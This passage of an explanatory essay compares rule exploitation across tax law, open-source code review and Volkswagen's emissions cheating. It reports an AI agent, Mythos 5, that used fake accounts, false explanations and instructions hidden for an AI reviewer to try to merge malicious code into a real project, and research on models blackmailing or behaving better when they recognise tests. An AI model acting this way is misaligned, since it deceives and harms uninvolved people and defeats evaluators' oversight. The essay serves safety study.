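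The models were much worse at telling which schemes fail. The researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme no longer worked, and Claude Sonnet 4 still rated 20 of the 36 altered schemes as at least arguable. A tax avoider who used these models would have needed an expert, often at more than $1,000 an hour, to pick out the few good schemes from the many bad ones. In SocioHack, the simulator did that sorting for free. Schneier said in 2021 that an AI system would need this feedback. Real tax law provides it slowly, through audits and court cases that may come years later.

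Models scored much lower on a test that used other kinds of law. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, had lawyers plant a serious flaw in existing statutes, for example by narrowing a definition so that conduct the law was meant to ban became legal. They gave six models the original and altered versions and asked what was wrong. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

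SocioHack's 61% is higher than Sadler and Sherburn's 10% partly because the two studies measure success differently. SocioHack gives credit if any of 60 plans matches an amendment, while Sadler and Sherburn report the average success of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would be 99.8%, by the same arithmetic as in Peterson's model of repeated drafts. The true figure would probably be far lower, since a model may solve the easy puzzles every time but never solve the hard ones.

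These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors reason much better, so the scores probably understate what newer models can do. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers in Germany who, by November 2026, had used language models to find what they describe as a substantial number of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. The researchers published only those they thought would do no serious harm, and they note that courts neutralise most exploits by interpreting the law.

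### Precise rules and open standards

These results make it more plausible that an AI system can study an organisation with little effort (premise 3), at least where the rules are written down. They don't show how much having written rules helped, because no condition in SocioHack hid the rules or made them vaguer. The model always saw the full text and the exact points for every outcome, and few real rules provide such points. The closest comparison is between the two search methods that didn't train the model. On the historical rules, prompting the model repeatedly with the growing list of patches worked less well than drawing 60 plans without the list, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

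A direct test would give a model several versions of the same fictional rules. One might set a limit of 100 gold coins, another "a reasonable sum", and a third would reveal only whether each plan passed. The model would then have to learn from repeated checks, as the fish sellers in Chile did from inspectors' visits. The number of plans the model needs in each version would show how much the written rule helps an adversary.

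Lawyers have debated a similar choice for decades. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to follow and apply. For example, if a precise rule costs a government €100,000 to work out, and interpreting a standard costs each firm €500, the rule is cheaper overall once more than 200 firms need to know what the law requires.

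A standard is harder to exploit than a rule because it has no fixed line to stay just inside. Many countries' tax laws therefore include *general anti-avoidance rules*, which are standards despite their name. They let a tax authority or court disregard a transaction that complies with the wording of the law if its main purpose was to gain an advantage the law did not intend. The scheme that o1-preview devised complies with the text, but its discoverers still expect it to lose.

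This protection burdens honest people. A firm with an ordinary reason for an unusual transaction can't be sure how a court will see it, so it may pay for advice it shouldn't need or give up a legitimate deal. Large firms can afford the advice more easily than small ones. Officials also gain discretion, which they may use inconsistently or against people they dislike. In an article on tax avoidance and computing, Jagła reports that courts have applied the EU's doctrine of "artificial arrangements" inconsistently because its criteria are vague.

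Cheap legal advice from AI would lower some of these costs, since an honest firm could also ask a model how a court is likely to rule. But the better a model predicts the courts, the more a standard works like a rule for anyone who uses the model, including tax avoiders. Where courts rule inconsistently, the model can't help the honest firm much, while someone willing to gamble may welcome the uncertainty. Standards also allow a kind of cheating that fixed rules prevent. If a firm only has to take precautions that are reasonable given their cost, it can exaggerate the cost to justify taking fewer.

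Anti-avoidance rules also depend on establishing what someone was trying to do. Speck (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, points out that tax law often considers the taxpayer's purpose, much as criminal law does. A test based on purpose may be hard to apply if a company tells an AI agent to maximise profit after tax and the agent finds an avoidance scheme by itself. It's possible that nobody at the company intended to avoid tax or understood the scheme.

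*Indicator deep dive* (Michel, 2026) describes laws that give some countries early warning of tax schemes by requiring advisers or taxpayers to report those with certain hallmarks. One hallmark is that the client must keep the scheme secret, and another is that the adviser's fee depends on the tax saved. Nobody has to identify the loophole before applying these hallmarks, but both depend on an adviser selling the scheme. A taxpayer who gets a scheme from a general-purpose AI model signs no secrecy agreement and pays no fee based on the savings.

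Vague rules are also harder for an organisation to audit and to apply fairly. If the payments office replaced its €10,000 threshold with an instruction to review any payment that looks unusual, a supplier would have no fixed amount to stay below. But an auditor could no longer tell from the file whether the clerks had reviewed the right payments, and the clerks might keep flagging an honest supplier's invoices because he has a foreign name. The lottery described earlier avoids these problems because it keeps the rules for suppliers clear and makes only the choice of payments to check uncertain.

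### Testing rules before they take effect

SocioHack suggests that rule-writers can counter the danger it describes by running the same search before they adopt a rule. Its trained model found more than half of the loopholes, which regulators had often closed only after someone exploited them. The paper stresses that the model's output is a list of hypotheses for experts to check, not legal advice.

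Researchers proposed using AI to find loopholes before there was evidence that it could. In Tax Notes (2022), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed a system called Shelter Check that would look for new tax-avoidance opportunities in draft laws, regulations and court opinions. Congressional staff could then reword a bill before the vote, and a judge could narrow a ruling before issuing it. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) takes a more formal approach, translating legal text into a specialised computer language that a planning program can search. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who compares law with software, recalls in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) that Microsoft began using a program called a model checker to find faults in device drivers before shipping them.

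Attackers can use the same tools. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes on an interview with Shapiro, records his view that this is inevitable, and mentions that lawyers have long searched debt contracts for underused clauses. The defender's main advantage is going first. If a legislature closes every loophole that a model finds, an attacker with the same model will mostly find ones that are already closed. But laws often stay in force for decades, and an attacker with next year's model may find others.

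Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders of software, and describes it as almost certain that models' skill at finding software flaws will carry over to the tax code. Laws take much longer to repair than software, however. Sadler and Sherburn give the example of a clause in Australia's constitution that had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members were found to be in breach, including the deputy prime minister, who had to resign. The resulting crisis lasted about 18 months, and the clause was too clear for any court to resolve the problem through interpretation.

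An organisation can usually change its manual faster than a country can change its constitution, so testing rules in advance may suit it better. The payments office could ask a model to plan how a fake supplier would get paid, and would probably learn within minutes that nobody checks whether suppliers exist. If it responded only by banning invoices from one suspicious address, the fix would fail in the same way as many of SocioHack's patches, which targeted the visible trick but left the opportunity in place. Testing the manual also can't find weaknesses that exist only in practice, such as a manager who signs without reading.

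## An AI agent's attempt to get malicious code into a software project

An attacker who wants to exploit a weakness that exists only in practice has to deal with the people who carry out the procedure. In July 2026, an AI model under test tried this on the maintainer of a real software project, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### How open-source projects accept code

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to read and use, and most projects also accept changes from strangers. On GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, a contributor copies the code, edits the copy and submits a *pull request*, a proposal to add the edits to the original. Anyone can see the changed lines, and other users can usually comment on them. A maintainer, who has the right to change the project's code, then reviews the proposal and rejects it, asks for corrections or *merges* it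 into the project. People who install the next version run the merged code, usually without reading it. An attacker who gets malicious code merged can therefore reach these people through software they already trust, which is called a *supply-chain attack*.

This review process is easy to understand and leaves a good audit trail, but it is only partly predictable. A contributor knows that a maintainer must approve the change, but often can't tell when the maintainer will review it or how carefully. Many maintainers review code in their spare time, without a fixed schedule.

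### The attempt

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could attack computer networks by having each retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately left internet access on. It also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what Anthropic's models will do in these tasks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

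In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, failed, and then looked for software that the target network might be using. It chose a project whose developer's email domain also appeared in the network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The developer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account under an invented name, submitted a pull request containing malicious code and emailed the developer, urging them to approve it.

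Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 changed the code to make it look harmless, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking for a merge. It also used a second fake account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. SC Media reports that Demir later told Reuters he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent and had begun to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request without merging it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

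The open process let Mythos 5 propose its code, but it also let Demir, a stranger, read the code and object. He would never have seen it in a company that reviews changes privately. He still had to choose to look, and UK AISI acknowledge that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The institute's own checks were slower. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but they had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

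Mistakes in the instructions may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, these mistakes led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The instructions did not specifically forbid deceiving people, because the institute had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

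### Replaying the decision

The institute then investigated how far alignment failures had contributed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. The main question was whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person because it believed the person was a simulated character.

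A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so software periodically replaces the text with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They made versions of it by removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

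With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25. An explicit ban therefore worked much better than information from which the model could have inferred that it should stop. But someone has to foresee an action to ban it, and the institute had not foreseen this one.

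Five other models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued. The mismatch between answers and behaviour depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 often cited details from the project's public page as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The most common bad argument, found in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Others were that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools (83%) or that the project invited contributions (49%). These are ordinary features of real projects that use AI or want outside help, but Mythos 5 treated them as bait left by the test's designers.

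Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, though they had no access to the training process. Such reasoning also makes oversight harder. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

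### Results for other models

The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each scenario, a model had a cybersecurity task with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not carry out such an attack. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

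| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
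| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they more often recognised the scenarios as tests of alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5. The attack rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

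The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because that model mostly cited practical obstacles. Even Mythos 5 got stuck in one run because it couldn't set up an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up check. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past such barriers.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in the replays but almost never delivered malicious code in the new scenarios. In the replays, each model inherited a summary of an attack already under way, so these models may be more willing to continue an attack than to start one. The comparison is rough, because preparations also counted as continuing the attack in the replays. If the difference is real, an AI agent that takes over another's unfinished work in an organisation may carry on with a plan it would not have chosen.

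### The XZ Utils backdoor

People had already attacked an open-source project in a similar way, but much more patiently. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. For years Lasse Collin did most of the maintenance. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. In 2022 other accounts with little history elsewhere complained on the project's public mailing list that updates were too slow and urged Collin to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to merge code and publish releases.

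In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let the attacker run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Jia Tan then encouraged Linux distributors to adopt it. When some distributors noticed errors, Jia Tan offered an innocent explanation and a supposed fix. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or proved that the same people controlled both the Jia Tan account and the accounts that complained.

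Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor in March 2024, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. He was measuring the database's performance and noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor on a public security mailing list.

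### What each attacker had to know

Both attackers needed to know the basic rule that a maintainer's approval gets code into the project, which anyone can learn in minutes. The timing of reviews mattered little because reviews followed no schedule.

Mythos 5 and Jia Tan differed more in how they dealt with the review itself. Mythos 5 sent its code through the normal review and tried to talk people out of their objections, while Jia Tan became one of the reviewers. Jia Tan also benefited because part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged releases, which few people compared with the public code. The procedure for proposing changes was easy to understand, but it did not cover everything that reached users.

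In the XZ case, the most valuable thing to know was how one person, Collin, would respond. Someone could learn this about the payments office only by watching or testing its staff, but anyone can see from an open-source project's public record who approves changes, how long they take and whether they seem overworked. Collin's mailing list showed that he was short of help, and the complaints made Jia Tan's help more attractive to him.

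Mythos 5 used the same kind of public information with less skill. It researched the maintainers and noticed that its target used an AI coding assistant, so it also hid instructions for that assistant in a message posted to another of the developer's projects. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other runs Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to influence that system. It could predict AI review with little effort from general knowledge of how developers now work, but it failed at the harder task of predicting how the maintainer and a sceptical stranger would respond to pressure.

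In both cases the procedure left a decision to people, and the attackers pressed them to make it. Requiring two maintainers to approve each change would have made this harder, especially if the contributor could not choose the second maintainer. But a project with one active maintainer can't follow that rule, and an attacker can see from its public history that it has only one.

AI agents can also try again more easily than people can. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, while Mythos 5 lost little when the maintainer rejected its code. One agent in the institute's test left public messages about how to reuse its accounts, and later agents working on the same task found and used them. In Peterson's model of repeated drafts, each attempt has the same chance of success, but agents that share what they learn could improve their chances over time.

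No procedure told Freund to time his logins, so anyone planning the backdoor could not have read about this check in a manual, and those responsible for XZ could not have relied on it. Demir's check was somewhat closer to a procedure, because public review invites comments from strangers, but no rule required him to run the code. An organisation can't show an auditor that somebody will happen to notice a half-second delay. It can make such discoveries more likely, though still unpredictable, by giving staff time to investigate oddities and a way to report them.

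These cases are also a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed. The public knows about the XZ backdoor because Freund was curious, and a successful attack of the same kind might still be undiscovered. The AI case is a single attempt, made under conditions that ordinary users of Mythos 5 don't have. Neither case includes a comparison with a similar project whose procedure is less public, so nobody can say how much the openness helped the attackers, or whether it helped the defenders more.

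The institute's simulated scenarios could help to test whether knowing a project's procedure makes an attack more likely to succeed. Researchers could keep the software and the task the same but hide the maintainer's identity in half of the runs, or choose a second reviewer at random. If attacks succeeded just as often when the review was harder to predict, knowing the procedure would not explain their success. The existing scenarios measure how often models attempt an attack, so this test would also need realistic reviewers who could accept or reject the code.

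### Technical attacks and defenders' routines

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes another incident from that July. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A model can break in through a software flaw without knowing how the defenders work. If nobody on a test network reviews alerts or decides whether to follow up on a strange login, a successful attack shows technical skill but does not show whether the model could exploit defenders' routines. To test that, evaluators would have to staff the network with people who follow a written procedure and sometimes depart from it. They could then compare agents that had watched those people at work with agents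 that had read only the procedure.

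## Diesel cars and AI models that recognise a standard test

A test is also a procedure, and if it never changes, the party being tested may learn to recognise it. Volkswagen took advantage of this for years in the laboratory tests its diesel cars had to pass. Many AI models can also tell tests from real use, although probably nobody set out to teach them to.

### A fixed drive in a laboratory

A new car model has to pass an exhaust test before carmakers may sell it. For decades the main test took place on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that let a car drive in place. The driver follows a prescribed speed profile. The American profile for city driving, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km and includes frequent stops.

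Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the profile is standard and public so that an independent party can carry out the test transparently and fairly. If one car were tested on hills in January and another on a flat road in May, nobody could tell whether a difference in emissions came from the cars or the conditions. But a carmaker who knows the profile also knows what the test leaves out, such as hills and sharp bends.

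Volkswagen had a motive to use this knowledge. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), a serious health concern, and the ways of reducing NOx have drawbacks. For example, feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles at normal load, but the rules required 120,000.

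### How the software recognised the test

Contag and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the software of the engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch. When the engine started within broad ranges of temperature and air pressure, the software treated the drive as a test. It then checked for anything that ruled a test out.

From 2007 the main check was distance. The software stored pairs of curves that gave the least and the greatest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a known test. Let $d(t)$ be the distance covered by time $t$, and let $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ be the lower and upper curves of pair $i$. The car stayed in test mode only if at least one pair satisfied

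$$\ell_i(\tau)\le d(\tau)\le u_i(\tau)\quad\text{for every }\tau\le t$$

A long wait at a red light soon took a car outside every pair of curves, and the engine then switched to its dirtier road settings. Some software versions from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, because a car on test rollers doesn't need to be steered. Turning the wheel more than 20° for over a second ruled out the three loosest profiles. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen when these versions appeared.

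The software could safely mistake ordinary driving for a test, because the car would only run clean for a while. The opposite mistake could make the car fail the test. Cruder methods relied on the same difference. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors used the air conditioning in some Cadillacs to rule out a test, since testers kept it off and a car with it on was probably on the road. Contag and colleagues also found a simple timer in the Fiat 500X, which works because official tests are short.

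The researchers wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's method in other versions of the software. It found the method in 406 of the 924 versions it could analyse. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of those 406.

### Measurements on the road

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

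The two worst cars, both Volkswagens, had passed the standard test in a laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less, so cold engines could not explain the higher emissions on the road. The researchers drew no conclusions about cars beyond these three.

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged in a notice of violation that Volkswagen had installed software in 2.0-litre diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 to get around emission standards. It alleged that these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In a second notice, in November, it alleged that certain 3.0-litre models emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty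 to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

A carmaker can also exploit a fixed test without using software that recognises it. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The makers mostly argued that legal exemptions let them turn down the emission controls in some conditions. If a test covers only mild temperatures and gentle driving, an engine tuned for those conditions will pass and may still pollute heavily in others.

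### Europe's test on real roads

European officials had seen this gap before the scandal and were already working on a new test. In 2013 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared two options in *A complementary emissions test for light-duty vehicles*. One was to keep the rollers but generate a random speed profile for each test, and the other was to drive on real roads with portable equipment. Random profiles would have let laboratories use their existing equipment, but the road test covered more kinds of driving and seemed harder for a car to detect. The Commission eventually chose the road test.

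New car models have had to pass the road test since September 2017, along with an improved laboratory test. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) specifies ranges for the trip instead of a single driving profile. A trip takes 90 to 120 minutes and has roughly equal parts of urban, rural and motorway driving, each at least 16 km long. Normal conditions are temperatures from 0 to 30 °C and altitudes up to 700 metres, and extended conditions widen these limits to −7 °C, 35 °C and 1,300 metres. The driver uses the air conditioning as a customer might, so the trick in the Cadillacs would no longer work.

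The test works mainly because it resembles ordinary driving. It depends little on surprise, since the rules are public and the approval authority proposes the route. Software could still check for a long trip that goes from town to countryside to motorway, but many real journeys follow that pattern too. To avoid detection, the car would have to run clean on all of them, and the more of them there are, the less the maker gains from cheating.

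Measurements on the road are less precise than those in a laboratory, so the regulation allows a margin. The limit on the road is the laboratory limit, 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for a diesel car, multiplied by a *conformity factor*. The first factor included extra margin to give manufacturers time to adapt.

| Standard | Factor applied from | Conformity factor | Road limit for a diesel car |
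|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d | 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road measurements of 117 cars since 2015. Most of the diesels approved before the road test existed emitted up to several grams of NOx per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their road limits. Because this compares cars approved before and after the change, some of the improvement may come from stricter enforcement and the fear of another scandal. But the Centre attributes it to the new test, which forced manufacturers to improve their exhaust treatment and keep it working in all the conditions the rules cover.

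The Centre tested the new cars under the official road-test conditions, so its results don't show how the cars behave outside those conditions. The rules are also more lenient near the edges of those conditions. In British tests, the Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit divides a car's results by 1.6 if the temperature drops below 3 °C. A Euro 6d diesel could therefore emit 183 mg/km throughout a cold trip and still pass. Regulators have since widened the ranges, and normal conditions extend to 35 °C in a later stage of Euro 6e (ICCT, 2022). The next standard, Euro 7, has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*.

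### How researchers measure test recognition in AI models

Evaluators standardise AI tests for much the same reasons regulators standardised the drive on rollers. A developer wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last one, and outsiders want to compare companies and repeat their results. All of this is easiest when every model gets the same tasks, instructions and scoring. But test tasks often differ from ordinary work. An assistant in real use, for example, rarely finds proof of an executive's affair in the same inbox as news that the executive plans to shut it down.

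*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment (real use). The term does not imply that a model is conscious. In an early example from 2024, Anthropic hid an irrelevant sentence in a long text to test whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model's answer included a remark that someone might have put the sentence there to test its attention.

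The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count such remarks in a model's answers and written reasoning. This method misses some cases because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it.

Researchers can instead show a model transcripts of tests and of real use, and ask which are which. They usually report the result as an AUROC. If $s_T$ is the model's suspicion score for a random test transcript and $s_D$ its score for a random transcript from real use, then

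$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_T>s_D)+\tfrac12P(s_T=s_D)$$

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at recognising evaluations, compared with 0.92 for people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* found that asking every model the same questions, instead of adapting them to each model, can understate awareness by up to 0.08.

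A model might not answer such questions truthfully, and being asked may make it more likely to treat the prompt as a test. Researchers therefore also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about which kind of prompt they are processing, though they might not use it when deciding what to do.

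These measures may not agree, so a single score can be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks should specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

### Results that developers no longer trust

Developers have started to discount some of their own tests. In October 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had tested the model in scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. It withheld the full results because the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test (passage quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when its output included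 no such remarks.

In another case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Anthropic reports significantly more remarks of this kind from the newer Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. The model's internal activity also appears to largely distinguish tests from real use. Other developers report less of a problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, found that Beam mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as with ordinary prompts. The exception was a set of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, where remarking on the user's aim may help a model do better.

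### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to compare how it behaves when it treats a situation as a test and when it does not.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Agentic Misalignment*. In their scenario, Claude Opus 4 handles a fictional company's email and can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers told the model to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test.

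This large gap doesn't prove that the model's conclusion caused its behaviour. Every run used the same scenario, and the model's conclusion determined which group each run fell into. Something else in its reasoning may have led it both to treat the situation as real and to choose blackmail.

In 2025, Anthropic tested more directly whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Its researchers identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, so recognition had apparently made the model look better. Even then, the model misbehaved no more than its predecessors. Suppressing these patterns might also have disrupted other processes, such as the model's ability to detect suspicious requests.

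Recognising a test affects some models more than others. Anthropic describes the effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest so far. In the UK AISI replays, evidence that the maintainer was a real person did not stop Mythos 5. Recognition can change behaviour, sometimes by a lot, but an AUROC alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

An imperfect ability to recognise tests could still matter if a model behaved well unless it could rule out a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Suppose that the model's suspicion scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the AUROC is 0.83. If the model misbehaves only when its suspicion score is below a threshold that 1% of tests fall under, it will misbehave in about 16% of real uses. With an AUROC of 0.92, the figure is 37%.

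More tests would help catch such a model. If each test has an independent 1% chance of revealing the misbehaviour, 100 tests have a 63% chance of revealing it. But a hundred variants of three scenarios are not independent, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others.

### Written software and learned recognition

People designed Volkswagen's software to detect the test and change the engine settings in response. An AI model may learn to recognise tests and change its behaviour without anyone planning it. Its training text probably includes published tests and discussions of them, so the model can learn what tests look like. If developers then reward good behaviour mostly in artificial situations, the model may learn to behave well mainly in such situations.

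Learned recognition is also more flexible. Volkswagen's software compared each trip with at most ten stored profiles, and it would have missed a test whose profile fell outside their curves until an engineer added another pair of curves. A language model can notice that a company's name sounds invented or that a dilemma is too neat, even in a test it has never seen. Changing the names and numbers may do little to prevent recognition if every scenario still reads like a test.

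The problem is also harder to find in a model than in a car's software. Contag and colleagues could point to the lines of code that compared distance with time, and their program could check another version of the software in under two minutes on average. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. A probe can detect that a model distinguishes tests from real use, but researchers need further experiments to learn whether the distinction affects what the model does.

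Large fines give carmakers a reason not to write cheating software, but they can't stop a developer from accidentally producing a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers also benefit when their models do well in tests, as carmakers did. Without intending to deceive anyone, a company might keep adjusting its training until the model passes a familiar set of scenarios, and so improve its behaviour in those scenarios more than elsewhere.

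Mistaking real use for a test also has different consequences for cars and models. A Volkswagen polluted less when its software misclassified an ordinary drive as a test. A model may do things in a test that it would not do in real use, because it treats the people involved as characters, so it may harm someone if it mistakes a real situation for a test. Evaluators who make real and simulated tasks hard to tell apart therefore have to make sure that the model also behaves acceptably when it assumes that nothing is real.

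### Varied tests, realistic tests and data from real use

One remedy is to vary the test, as the Joint Research Centre considered doing with random speed profiles. Evaluators can write new scenarios for every round and keep them secret until then. However, a change in the results may then come from the scenarios and not from the models. Even if all scenarios are equally difficult, chance adds noise. Suppose two models each misbehave 10% of the time and each gets its own 100 scenarios. The difference between their measured rates has a standard error of

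$$\sqrt{2\times\frac{0.1\times0.9}{100}}\approx 4.2\text{ percentage points}$$

so a gap of five points between two equally safe models would not be unusual. Differences in difficulty between the two sets would add to this error.

Evaluators can still compare the models in a round fairly if they give every model the same new scenarios. The results won't be fairly comparable with last year's, but evaluators could run the old models on the new scenarios if those models are still available. The new scenarios also have to vary the features that let models recognise a test, which Anthropic's many versions of three scenarios apparently did not do.

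Another remedy is to make tests more realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This lets researchers separate signs of a test in the environment, such as unconvincing files, from signs in the task itself. They can fix the files, but the task is harder to disguise because many of the dangers evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however well the evaluators build it.

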